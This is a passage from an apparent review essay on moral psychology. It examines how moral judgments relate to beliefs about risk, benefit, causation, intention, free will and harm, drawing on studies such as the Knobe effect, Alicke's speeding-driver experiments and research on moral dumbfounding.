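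Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether the correlation between perceived risk and benefit across items depends on asking people for both ratings. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which found the inverse pattern among both AI experts and the public, suggests that people align the two ratings to avoid ambivalence, but someone who gives only one rating has no second rating to align it with. Skagerlund and colleagues had about 600 young Swedish adults judge 64 activities. One group rated only risk, another only benefit, and a third both. The correlation was −0.85 in the group that rated both, and −0.86 between the risk-only group's ratings and the benefit-only group's.

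So the pattern does not depend on asking for both ratings. But nobody in the separate groups gave both, so the −0.86 cannot show that anyone drew two estimates from one feeling. It could reflect common knowledge. When Skagerlund and colleagues gave almost the same list to a group of students, the students rated taking ecstasy, taking cocaine, smoking and shoplifting as the riskiest activities, and drinking water, resting and reading as the safest. Smoking is more dangerous than reading and does people less good. The argument that risk and benefit should rise together assumes that societies ban things that are both dangerous and useless, but this list includes several illegal activities.

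Skagerlund and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about individuals from group averages. In the group that rated both risks and benefits, they also calculated a correlation for each person from that person's 64 pairs of ratings, and these correlations averaged −0.50. Individuals therefore tended to rate riskier items as less beneficial, but people will also do this if they simply know that some activities, such as smoking, are riskier and less beneficial than others, such as reading.

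A German survey, *Exploring motivations, information behavior, perceptions, and intentions among dietary supplement users*, avoids this problem because everyone judged the same thing. Among about 800 users, those who saw more risk in supplements tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.31. General attitude to supplements correlated −0.18 with perceived risk and 0.41 with perceived benefit. If attitude alone connected the two ratings, their correlation should be about the product of these figures, or −0.07. The survey may have measured attitude imperfectly, but its questions would have to be very poor to account for the gap. Something else probably connects the ratings as well, perhaps that people infer one from the other.

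### Do reflective people match less?

If a mental shortcut links perceived risks to perceived benefits, people who check their first reactions should show a weaker link. Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 university students a set of mental tests, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who did better on this test, and on tests of intelligence and numeracy, showed a weaker link between perceived risk and benefit. Once Skagerlund and colleagues allowed for intelligence, numeracy no longer made a difference, but cognitive reflection still did, with a correlation of 0.32. They urge caution, and with 41 students and so many tests, this result could easily be due to chance.

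Dan Kahan expects the opposite when people have a view to defend. Writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, he cites his own team's evidence that people who understand science better fit their beliefs about risk more closely to their group's values. Both claims could be true, since few people have a view to defend about the dangers of bowling and many have one about climate change. Researchers could test this by having the same people judge both kinds of topic. If reflective people matched perceived risks to perceived benefits less closely on bowling but more closely on the death penalty, the affect heuristic could not fully explain the moral cases.

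### Dislike and moral disapproval

Liking or disliking something is different from judging it morally. A gardener may dread pesticides as poisons but see nothing wrong with a neighbour who sprays them, and a vegetarian may love the smell of bacon but think it wrong to eat. Still, people usually dislike what they condemn. Perhaps people who condemn executions expect few benefits from them only because they dislike them, as others might dislike food preservatives, and the moral content of the judgment makes no difference.

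This possibility is compatible with the theory of moral coherence, because Liu and colleagues treat moral evaluation as one kind of evaluation, though an especially important kind that people care about deeply. On that view, moral disapproval may affect factual beliefs more than a distaste for preservatives does, but only because it is a stronger feeling.

The Swedish list included two acts that most people condemn, shoplifting and cheating on a partner. Of all 64 activities, the students rated shoplifting the least beneficial and cheating the second least, below cocaine. They also thought shoplifting was riskier than skydiving. Since a successful shoplifter gets free goods, the low benefit rating may reflect disapproval. But the students may have been thinking of the shopkeeper's losses, and someone who disliked shoplifting without thinking it wrong could have given the same answers.

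To find out whether disapproval adds anything, researchers need to separate it from dislike. They could ask people how they feel about eating meat and, separately, how wrong they think it is. Then they could check whether, among people who report equally warm feelings about it, those who think it wrong also think it less healthy. But such answers measure feelings imperfectly. People who think meat-eating wrong probably like it less than their answers show, so moral judgment may seem to matter only because it reflects dislike that the question about feelings missed.

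An experiment would be more convincing. Suppose two groups read about the same planned dam. One group learns that it will flood a burial ground against the families' wishes, and the other that it will be an eyesore in a much-loved valley. The researchers adjust the two texts until both groups dislike the dam equally, and then ask how likely it is to burst. The moral objection must not itself be evidence that the dam is unsafe, as it would be if the builders had bribed the safety inspectors. Experiments about a parent who leaves a child alone vary the moral judgment in a similar way, by making the parent's reason for leaving better or worse.

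If the first group thought the dam more likely to burst than the second did, moral disapproval would have had an effect beyond that of equal dislike. If both groups gave the same estimate, and it was higher than that of people who had read neither objection, moral judgments would still be changing factual beliefs, but only by making people dislike the dam, as the ugly wall did for the second group.

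## How blame affects judgments of cause, intention and foresight

Someone who blames a driver for a crash usually believes that the driver caused it, and either meant to or should have seen it coming. Liu and colleagues expect moral coherence to shape beliefs like these too, so that people who want to blame someone come to believe that the person had more control over the harm, and intended more of it, than the evidence supports.

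### From facts to blame

In most theories of blame, people judge the facts before they assign blame. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) reviews several of these theories. Shaver's describes how people ought to assign blame. An observer considers whether a person caused the harm, knew it might happen, intended it, acted freely and understood that it was wrong, and blames the person only after hearing and rejecting any excuses. Courts follow a similar order, so the same killing can be murder or manslaughter depending on what the killer intended.

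Ordinary people seem to look for facts in much the same order. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, proposed that people who learn of a bad event first ask who caused it and then whether that person did so intentionally. If so, they ask about the person's reasons, and if not, they ask whether the person could have prevented it. In *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (2017), participants who could choose what to find out about a bad event mostly asked for information in this order.

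The facts also affect how much people blame. Cushman (2008), whose experiments Guglielmo describes, varied a story about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class, by changing whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would burn him, and whether it did. Participants' judgments of how wrong the act was depended on what Jenny wanted and believed, while how much they blamed her also depended on whether her partner got burned. But this design leaves little room for blame to affect beliefs, because participants knew what Jenny wanted and believed. Outside such experiments, people have to work out what someone wanted and believed, and if they already blame that person, this may affect what they conclude.

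### The chairman

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of those who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said he had helped the environment intentionally.

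In both stories the chairman foresees a side effect and doesn't care about it, so his state of mind seems the same. Philosophers and psychologists call the difference in people's answers the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. Knobe found it again using a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill and doesn't care what happens to the men. When the order moved the men into the line of fire, 77% of participants said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out, only 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across the two experiments, participants rated the blame deserved for bad side effects at an average of 4.8 out of 6, but the praise deserved for good ones at only 1.4.

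Few findings in this field have replicated as well as the Knobe effect. FORRT's public record of replications lists two successful attempts in its entry *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. In one of them, *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) found a somewhat larger effect than Knobe had. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave the chairman's story to 2,295 people in a random sample of the German population. In the harm version, 90.5% said the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version.

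*سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), however, reports that 416 Iranian students showed no such asymmetry in any of 16 stories. Only 26 students read each story, but a gap as wide as Knobe's should be visible even in groups of that size. The new stories may have differed from Knobe's in some way that matters, or the Persian word for "intentionally" may have different implications than the English one.

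### The speeding driver

Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, looked for a similar effect on judgments of cause. He had 174 students read about John, who is driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hits another car at an intersection and injures its driver. John is hurrying to get home before his parents so that he can hide either an anniversary present for them or a vial of cocaine, depending on the version. The story also included a second cause of the accident, and the students completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was".

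| Second cause in the story | Named John (present) | Named John (cocaine) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| Branch hiding the stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| Other driver ran the stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

In total, 43 of 87 students named John when he was hiding a present, and 69 of 87 did when he was hiding cocaine. When John had cocaine at home, most students named him even if the other driver had run a stop sign.

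The students also rated how far John was a cause of the accident, from 0 to 10. The motive affected these ratings much less, with averages of 5.7 for the present and 6.5 for the cocaine. The motive made no clear difference to how much money they awarded the injured driver. Some of the gap in the ratings may also come from students reasonably suspecting that a man who keeps cocaine had taken some before driving, or that he drives recklessly in general.

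In Alicke's second study, 290 students read about Robert, who misses a concert after four mishaps that each delay him by the same amount. One mishap was his own fault, such as a ticket for driving at 60 in a 25 zone, and the other three were mostly bad luck. The students then listed ways events could have gone differently, and they mentioned the blameworthy mishap most. But that may be because it was the easiest to change, since Robert could have decided not to speed but couldn't have stopped a police officer from mistaking his car for a stolen one.

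### Three explanations

Alicke himself attributes the effect to motivated reasoning, an explanation he later developed into a theory of "culpable control". In his account, people immediately disapprove of a wrongdoer and want to blame him, so they exaggerate how much he caused, intended or controlled what happened to justify the blame. If this is right, their factual beliefs really do change, and usually become less accurate. They would also accept facts that make the wrongdoer look worse more readily than facts that excuse him.

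Knobe thinks moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily think about intention, so no distortion is needed to explain their answers. In an account he developed with Philip Pettit, people compare a person's attitude with the one they would expect. They expect a chairman to be at least a little reluctant to harm the environment and a little keen to help it. A chairman who doesn't care either way is therefore too willing to do harm, and people count the harm as intentional. He is also not keen enough to help, so they don't count the help as intentional. People who reason this way understand the chairman's state of mind. They should give the same answer whether or not they are angry with him, and an excuse should change their answer only if it changes what they expect of him.

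A third possibility is that moral judgments change what people say about the chairman without changing what they believe about him. In everyday speech, "he didn't do it intentionally" is an excuse. Someone who thinks the chairman behaved disgracefully may be unwilling to say it, even if they believe he wasn't aiming to cause harm. Similarly, "who caused the accident?" often means "whose fault was it?" The philosophers Adams and Steadman raised a worry of this kind about the chairman. In his reply, Knobe notes that they accept his findings about how people use "intentionally" but question what that usage reveals. If they are right, the effect should shrink when people can condemn the chairman in some other way, or when researchers ask about causes in words that can't be mistaken for a question about fault.

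Of the three explanations, only Alicke's implies that people are making a factual mistake. In Knobe's, they are applying a concept that philosophers had misunderstood, and in the third, they are answering a question that the researcher didn't mean to ask.

### Changing the question

Knobe's participants could only say whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In *Can Unintended Side Effects Be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) let people choose among several descriptions of what he did. Their participants rarely said that he had harmed it intentionally, and they distinguished this from harming it knowingly. This supports the third explanation. Many people who say "yes" to Knobe's question probably mean, correctly, that the chairman knew what he was doing and went ahead anyway.

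Knobe and the German researchers also asked about blame. In the German survey, the blame question came first, and people rated the chairman's blame at an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Although they had already had this chance to condemn him, nine in ten still answered "yes" when asked about intention. So people do not call the harm intentional merely because they have no other way to express disapproval. But they may have felt that answering "no" would take back some of the blame they had just given.

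Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also checked which people were most likely to call the harm intentional. If a desire to blame produces these answers, groups that blame the chairman more should also see more intention. Overall, people who called the harm intentional blamed him more than those who didn't (5.3 compared with 3.7). But older people blamed him more than younger people did and were not clearly more likely to call the harm intentional. Managers, who might be expected to sympathise with a chairman, were about five percentage points more likely than other people to say the harm was intentional, though they did not blame him more. These comparisons are exploratory, and because 90% of people gave the same answer, there was little variation to explain. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues do not think their results rule out any of the theories.

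Samland and Waldmann (2016) tested the three explanations against one another for judgments of cause in *How Prescriptive Norms Influence Causal Inferences*. If people exaggerate a rule-breaker's influence, they should give higher estimates of how strongly the rule-breaker's act affected the outcome. If they take "caused" to mean "was accountable for", their answers should also depend on excuses, such as not knowing about the rule, even though these don't change what physically caused the event. Samland and Waldmann concluded from five experiments that people were judging accountability.

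This fits Alicke's data fairly well. John's speeding helped cause the accident in every version, and so did the oil, the branch or the other driver. Students who had to name one "primary" cause were therefore choosing between true answers. Alicke cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that people sometimes pick out a cause to put a "stain" on the person responsible. A student could do this without forming a false belief about the crash. The smaller difference in the 0-to-10 ratings is harder to explain this way, because nobody had to choose between causes. But "very much a cause" can also mean "very much at fault", and the students' ratings of John's responsibility followed almost the same pattern.

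### Do people cling to blame?

Alicke's explanation also predicts that when new facts come to light, people who want to blame someone will keep their first verdict and find reasons to discount an excuse.

Monroe and Malle (2019), in *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame*, gave participants an account of a bad act and then a new fact about its cause or about what the person was thinking. Participants changed their judgments according to how strong the new information was, and responded about equally to facts that made the act look worse and facts that made it look better. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) even found a "positivity bias", with larger changes when the new information put someone's behaviour in a better light, partly because such information led participants to see causes outside the person's control.

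These results count against a general desire to blame. They are less informative about cases where motivated reasoning is most likely, because participants had little reason to care about the strangers in the stories. Monroe and Malle did find bias when people judged someone outside their own group. A voter who learns that a hated politician has an excuse may therefore respond much more as Alicke expects. Even people who respond properly to new facts may have started from a biased judgment.

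### Bad luck and hindsight

People often judge the same act more harshly when it turns out badly, a tendency called outcome bias. Nobes et al. (2023) used a story about a character called Garmess, and participants assigned Garmess more blame and punishment when a man named Drake turned out to be an innocent family friend, although the rest of the story was identical. In another of Cushman's experiments, people punished someone more for rolling a die when the result was harmful, even though the roller could not have controlled it.

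In the best-known early study, Elaine Walster concluded in 1966 that people assign more responsibility for an accident when its consequences are more serious. Participants read about a man whose parked car rolled down a hill, with either minor or serious results. (Liu and colleagues describe the opposite finding, that participants judged the driver more harshly when his car did less damage, but this seems to be a slip, since they cite the study as an example of outcome bias.) Researchers have not always replicated Walster's result. *Attribution of responsibility for a bad accident*, a master's thesis with 180 participants, found no increase in responsibility as the consequences became more severe.

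Someone may blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one only because they think people should answer for the damage they do. Often, though, their beliefs about the facts change as well. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of how people use mental states in moral judgment, describes "backwards inference" from an outcome to what the person was thinking. It cites Kneer and Machery (2019), who found that observers blamed people more for severe harms partly because they inferred that those people had been more careless.

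Sometimes this inference is reasonable. Suppose one driver in five is careless, and careless drivers hit someone once in every thousand times they back out of a parking space, while careful drivers do so once in every ten thousand. An observer who knows only that a driver has hit someone should raise the probability that the driver was careless from 20% to about 71%. But if the observer already knows exactly how the driver checked the mirrors, the accident provides no further evidence of how carefully the driver checked them. And once a parked car has started rolling, chance mostly determines whether it hits a tree stump or a shop full of people, so the severity of the damage is poor evidence of how careful the owner was.

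People also show hindsight bias. Once they know that something happened, they overestimate how predictable it was, so a person who failed to prevent it looks negligent. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) compared harmful outcomes with neutral ones. People who knew that an act had done harm thought that harm had been more likely, and therefore saw more negligence and assigned more blame. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that this is a distortion, and some of the methods they tried for reducing it worked.

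Hindsight bias is some of the best evidence that people's factual beliefs change, since an estimate of probability is clearly a factual belief. But it is weak evidence that blame changes those beliefs. Knowing the outcome distorts the estimate, and the distorted estimate then increases the blame. The observer still reasons from facts to blame, as Shaver recommended, but starts from a mistaken estimate. Hindsight bias also affects judgments about elections and football matches, where nobody needs to be at fault.

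To test whether blame itself affects judgments of foresight, researchers would need to keep the outcome the same and change only how much the person deserves blame. They could tell all participants about John's crash, vary what he was hurrying home to hide, and ask how likely an accident was at 40 miles an hour on that road. They would also have to state that he was sober.

### Wrongdoing and free will

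People usually blame someone only if they think the person could have acted differently. Clark and colleagues argued in 2014 that the desire to blame also strengthens this belief, and that it affects what people believe about human beings in general. Liu and colleagues describe one of their studies, in which students who believed that a classmate had cheated in an exam reported a stronger belief in free will than students who had heard nothing about cheating. Clark tested the same hypothesis in ten studies in a dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, and also found that people thought morally bad historical figures had had more freedom of choice in their lives than good ones.

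Monroe and Ysidron (2019) ran three replications and found that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does something neutral. But they did not reliably find that immoral behaviour strengthens belief in free will in general. FORRT's *Free to punish* records the outcome as mixed.

Monroe and Ysidron also proposed a different explanation for the first finding: people see more free will in any departure from a norm, whether the act is good, bad or just strange. Someone who suddenly starts singing in a queue, for example, reveals more about what they have chosen than someone who just stands there. This explanation doesn't require a desire to punish. Consistent with it, Clark, Luguri and colleagues found in *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?* that people attribute more free will to good acts than to neutral ones. But Clark and other supporters of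 the motivated account replied in *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021) with 14 new studies of 4,014 people, which consistently supported their theory. Their findings also held in eight studies that tested the norm-based explanation. Clark and colleagues concede that the evidence is not decisive.

Another experiment, in *Forget the Folk* (Clark, Winegard and Baumeister, 2019), tests the motive more directly by asking people about compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine everything we do. Participants who first read an argument that people could be morally responsible without free will were less inclined to accept compatibilism, as we would expect if people accept it partly to protect moral responsibility. But the argument may also have changed what they took "free will" to mean, by separating it from responsibility.

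It is also unclear how far belief in free will is a factual belief. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister think that most people have no stable idea of what free will is. In the studies that reported failure rates, between 10% and 60% of participants failed questions that checked whether they had understood determinism. Monroe, Brady and Malle report in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (2016) that general beliefs about free will do not influence moral judgments. If so, a person who wants to punish a cheat gains little from changing their general beliefs about free will, and more from believing that this particular cheat had a choice.

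### Which factual beliefs change?

Beliefs about amounts or probabilities are a better test of whether moral judgments distort factual beliefs than beliefs about causes or intentions, because people can't easily use "forty dollars" to mean "he's to blame". By this standard, the studies of the chairman and the speeding driver provide little evidence of distortion. Their effects are large and have mostly been easy to replicate, but people seem to agree about what the chairman knew and how the crash happened, and differ mainly in the words they use to describe it. People also attribute more free will to individual wrongdoers, which may reflect a real change in belief, although researchers have not settled whether disapproval or surprise causes it. Hindsight clearly changes beliefs, but it does so even when no one is blamed.

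The clearest case of blame changing a factual belief comes from a study by Pizarro and colleagues (2006), which Liu and colleagues describe. Participants read about a man who left a restaurant without paying. Some were told that he did it on purpose, and others that he did it by accident. Those told he did it on purpose later remembered the bill as larger, even though everyone had read the same figure. However, some participants may have forgotten the figure and guessed, reasonably assuming that people are more tempted to run out on a big bill than a small one.

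## Perceived harm in apparently harmless taboo violations

The man who left without paying did cost the restaurant money, and blame affected only how large a bill people remembered. Other acts that people condemn seem to hurt nobody. If people who condemn such an act still believe it has a victim, the condemnation may have created that belief. Psychologists have studied this with short stories about people who break a taboo without apparent harm.

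### Stories written to have no victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) used five such stories. In three of them, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it, and a man breaks the promise he made to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) recount in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that students and other well-off Philadelphians generally saw nothing morally wrong in such acts if they thought nobody was hurt. Poorer participants, especially in Brazil, were more likely to condemn them. Haidt concluded that morality in these groups also covered respect for authority, tradition and natural law.

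The best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college. They have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed about 30 University of Virginia students about this story. At first, only 20% of the students said that what the siblings did was all right. The interviewer then challenged the others' reasons. Students worried about inbreeding, although the siblings had used contraception, or about emotional damage, although the story mentioned none. By the end, 32% accepted the siblings' behavior. The rest still condemned it, and many said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called keeping a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it "moral dumbfounding".

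The interviewers used the same method on a choice that had nothing to do with morality. They dipped a sterilised cockroach in a glass of juice and invited the student to drink it. If a student still refused after hearing that the cockroach carried no germs, they counted the student as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues object that revulsion is a good reason not to drink something. They also object that in the incest interviews, the interviewers counted "it's just wrong" as a failure to give a reason, although the student may have been stating a moral rule.

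### Intuition before reasons

Haidt used these interviews to support his 2001 social intuitionist model. In this model, a moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition, often a feeling such as disgust, and people look for reasons afterwards. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, quote Haidt's description of moral reasoning as "usually a post hoc construction, generated after a judgment has been reached".

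If Haidt is right, a student who says that Julie and Mark will suffer emotionally is not reporting what led to the verdict. But the student may still believe it. There are three ways in which someone could come to mention a harm like this:

- They expected the harm before they judged the act, and condemned it for that reason.
- They condemned the act and then inferred that it must have hurt someone.
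- They condemned the act and mentioned a harm only to persuade the interviewer, without believing in it.

A moral judgment has changed a factual belief only in people who conclude that an act is harmful because they judged it wrong. In an interview, all three groups would give the same answer.

### Dyadic completion

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues think that people routinely infer harm from wrongness. According to their theory of dyadic morality, people understand wrongdoing through a mental template with two roles, someone who intentionally does damage and someone vulnerable who suffers it. When an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, people automatically perceive one to complete the template. Gray calls this dyadic completion. It also works in reverse, when people see someone suffering and look for a culprit.

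The theory also holds that perceived harm makes an act seem more immoral, so the two effects can reinforce each other. Someone who learns from their parents that an act is wrong begins to see harm in it, and that perceived harm then makes the act seem worse. In 1890 John Harvey Kellogg, the physician behind the breakfast cereal, quoted a claim that neither plague, nor war, nor smallpox had been as disastrous for humanity as masturbation.

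In this theory, harm is whatever people perceive as harm, and the victim can be a soul, a family or a nation. This makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any objection to an act can be described as concern for some victim. It also means that some beliefs about harm are barely factual. Researchers could investigate whether incest damages a relationship, but whether cutting up a flag damages a nation depends partly on what the flag ought to mean.

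Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) tested dyadic completion in five experiments, using acts such as covering a Bible with faeces and watching animals mate for sexual pleasure. In the first experiment, people reported victims even when they had to answer quickly. In the next two, these apparently harmless wrongs evoked the idea of harm on implicit measures, which detect what an act brings to mind without asking people directly. In the last two, the wrongs led people to perceive more suffering.

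Inventing a victim to defend a verdict takes time, so people who name victims under time pressure are probably not making them up for the interviewer. Gray and his colleagues conclude that seeing an act as harmless is what takes effort. But speed does not show whether people perceived the harm before they reached the verdict. Someone who has believed for years that incest ruins families may think of the ruined family as quickly as they think "wrong". An implicit measure can also pick up a loose association between taboo acts and harm in someone who doesn't believe that anyone was hurt. The experiments on suffering come closer to showing that a moral judgment changes a perception, provided that the wrongness of the acts, and not just their unpleasantness, made the difference.

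### Do readers believe the story?

Haidt's argument depends on people accepting that Julie and Mark came to no harm. Royzman and colleagues tested this by having 24 students rate how believable they found the story, from 0 to 100, without asking whether the siblings had done wrong. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83). They were much less willing to believe that the siblings would never have sex again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), or that nothing bad would come of it for them or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of these assurances at 40 or lower.

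Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt had. Of these, 21 condemned the siblings, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds. The interviewer told them to assume that no harm had occurred or would occur. They picked an average of two harms from a list of five before this instruction and about 0.3 after it. At some point in the interview, 15 of them chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

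By Haidt's standard, most of these students were dumbfounded. But all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most of those who could explain why they had withdrawn them said they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

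Even among the seven students who did not condemn the siblings, five expected bad consequences for someone. They can't have inferred those consequences from a condemnation they never made, so some of the harm people see in the story must come from what they already assume about families. But only one of the seven expected the siblings' relationship to suffer, compared with 19 of the 21 who condemned them. Students may have condemned the siblings because they expected the relationship to suffer, or they may have inferred that it would suffer from their condemnation.

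In a third study, 53 students first judged the siblings. Four weeks later they reported whether they believed the assurances, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms no one. Fourteen students believed the assurances and thought that harmless violations were acceptable, so they had no apparent reason to condemn the siblings. Four of them had done so anyway, compared with 32 of the other 39. When Royzman and colleagues interviewed the four, one dropped her verdict, another decided that harmless violations could be wrong after all, and a third explained that he had only meant society disapproves, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

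Royzman and colleagues take this as evidence that people who condemn the siblings nearly always have reasons. It is weaker evidence that the reasons came first, because the students gave their verdicts four weeks before anyone asked them about harm and had time to adjust their beliefs to match. Royzman and colleagues concede that many participants may have inferred the harm from the wrongness, as Gray's theory predicts, but they think that people sincerely hold such beliefs. They found that students' beliefs about harm were not clearly related to their scores on standard questionnaires measuring the desire to make a good impression or appear consistent.

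Readers who believe the whole story can still object to the risk the siblings took, just as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Stanley and colleagues asked 238 Americans how likely harm had been in two stories, one about cousins who have sex and the other about a woman who cooks and eats human flesh. Those who thought harm more likely also judged the acts more wrong, with correlations of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibalism. In their last experiment, people judged the acts more harshly after the researchers drew their attention to harms that could have happened but didn't. Thinking about harm can therefore make people condemn an act more strongly, but they may have first condemned it for some other reason.

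The two teams disagree about disgust, which is central to Haidt's explanation. When Royzman and colleagues considered disgust together with doubts about the siblings' relationship, only the doubts predicted condemnation. In one of Stanley and colleagues' experiments, however, judgments of the cousins were more closely related to disgust (0.80) than to perceived risk (0.61). The results may differ because the teams asked about disgust differently. Royzman and colleagues asked about nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, while Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they were, a word people often use to express moral disapproval.

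### Is dumbfounding real?

Other researchers have since found dumbfounding, though less often than Haidt did. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found it in 20% and 16% of participants in their last two samples, or 32% and 24% if they also counted statements such as "it's just wrong".

In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh and colleagues argue that Royzman and colleagues explained moral dumbfounding away too easily. Royzman's third study initially found four dumbfounded students, and three of them stopped being counted as dumbfounded only after an interviewer confronted them with their inconsistencies, which is itself a kind of social pressure. McHugh and colleagues add that people may agree with a reason on a questionnaire without having based their judgment on it. They therefore excluded only participants who both mentioned a reason in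 their own words and endorsed it when asked. Later they also required people to apply a harm-based reason consistently across different situations. Few participants met all these conditions, and many of the others admitted that they had no reason.

These criteria may be too strict. People can rely on a belief without mentioning it, and someone who condemns incest because it damages families may overlook similar damage elsewhere. Royzman and colleagues probably credit people with too many reasons, and McHugh and colleagues with too few.

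McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, looked for dumbfounding outside the West, among Chinese students, Indians, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants read several stories and a series of counterarguments to each. They then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The table shows what percentage of those who said the act was wrong couldn't think of a reason.

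| Story | China | India | Mainly Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex | 7 of 23 (30%) | 33 of 109 (30%) | not used |
| Researcher eats flesh from a corpse | 13 of 37 (35%) | 44 of 148 (30%) | not used |
| Family eats its dead dog | not used | not used | 41 of 171 (24%) |
| Man pushed off a bridge to save five | 9 of 31 (29%) | 47 of 140 (34%) | 48 of 174 (28%) |

People were about as likely to be unable to give a reason for their judgment when a man had been pushed to his death to save five others as when two siblings had slept together. They almost certainly noticed that the man was harmed, but they may have thought that a "valid" reason would have to outweigh the five lives saved. Someone who can't give a reason may still believe that the act did harm, so dumbfounding is poor evidence that beliefs about harm play no part in a judgment.

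One experiment does support Haidt's claim that verdicts don't depend on having reasons ready. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a study of 1,686 participants, people under extra mental load gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but they did not change their verdicts. This is compatible with Gray's finding that people perceive victims quickly, since putting a belief into words and defending it can take more effort than having it.

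People may also lack reasons because nobody taught them any. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people learn to classify taboo acts as wrong without discussing them, because when incest comes up in conversation, people typically express disgust and change the subject. In January 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. If this account is right, many people who mention a harm in an interview are considering for the first time why incest is wrong.

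Participants may also be judging the person when they are asked about the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying their judgment of someone who committed a harmless but offensive act than when justifying their judgment of the act itself. Someone who thinks Julie and Mark were reckless has a reason to disapprove of them even if everything turned out well.

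### Harm, injustice or purity

If people condemn acts because of harm, those who condemn an act should generally believe that it does harm. But if they can condemn it on other grounds, their beliefs about harm are more likely to form after they have judged it wrong.

People do not condemn an act just because it causes harm. In a 2022 paper, Royzman and Borislow described people who knowingly hurt others for their own benefit, such as a boxer who hits an opponent to win and a student who leaves her boyfriend to concentrate on her work. Most people did not think these acts were morally wrong. Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, argue that people condemn harmful acts when they also find them unjust. They gave each of 888 Americans one of four such stories, in either a fair or an unfair version. In the fair version of one story, an employer lets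 two inexperienced workers go so that his company can finally make a profit. In the unfair version, he lets two hard-working employees go for slightly more profit. Nearly everyone recognised that the harm was foreseeable, but in every story more people judged the act wrong in the unfair version. Within each story, judgments of injustice and wrongness had a correlation of at least 0.82.

Correlations this high may mean that people treat "unjust" and "morally wrong" as nearly the same thing when someone has been hurt. The unfair versions also added misconduct, such as an illegal punch in the boxing match. All four stories had a victim, so they can't show whether people need to perceive a victim to judge an act wrong. Julie and Mark both consented, so it is hard to see whom they treated unjustly.

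Purity seems to explain that case better. Haidt's later moral foundations theory treats purity as a moral concern in its own right, and its questionnaire includes an item on whether people should avoid disgusting acts even if nobody is harmed. Royzman and colleagues point out that "it's disgusting" then becomes a legitimate reason for condemning an act. Haidt's interviewers had ruled it out by telling students that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting.

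Gray and his colleagues reply that people value purity because they think impurity leads to harm. Some students in a study by Royzman and colleagues did reason this way. The researchers asked students who thought breaking a moral norm was inherently wrong to give a further reason, and about 71% of the reasons concerned bad consequences for people in general. But these students had already said such acts were wrong even when they harmed nobody, so they may have mentioned consequences only because the researchers asked them to justify a conviction that didn't depend on consequences.

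### Harms that people cite without believing in them

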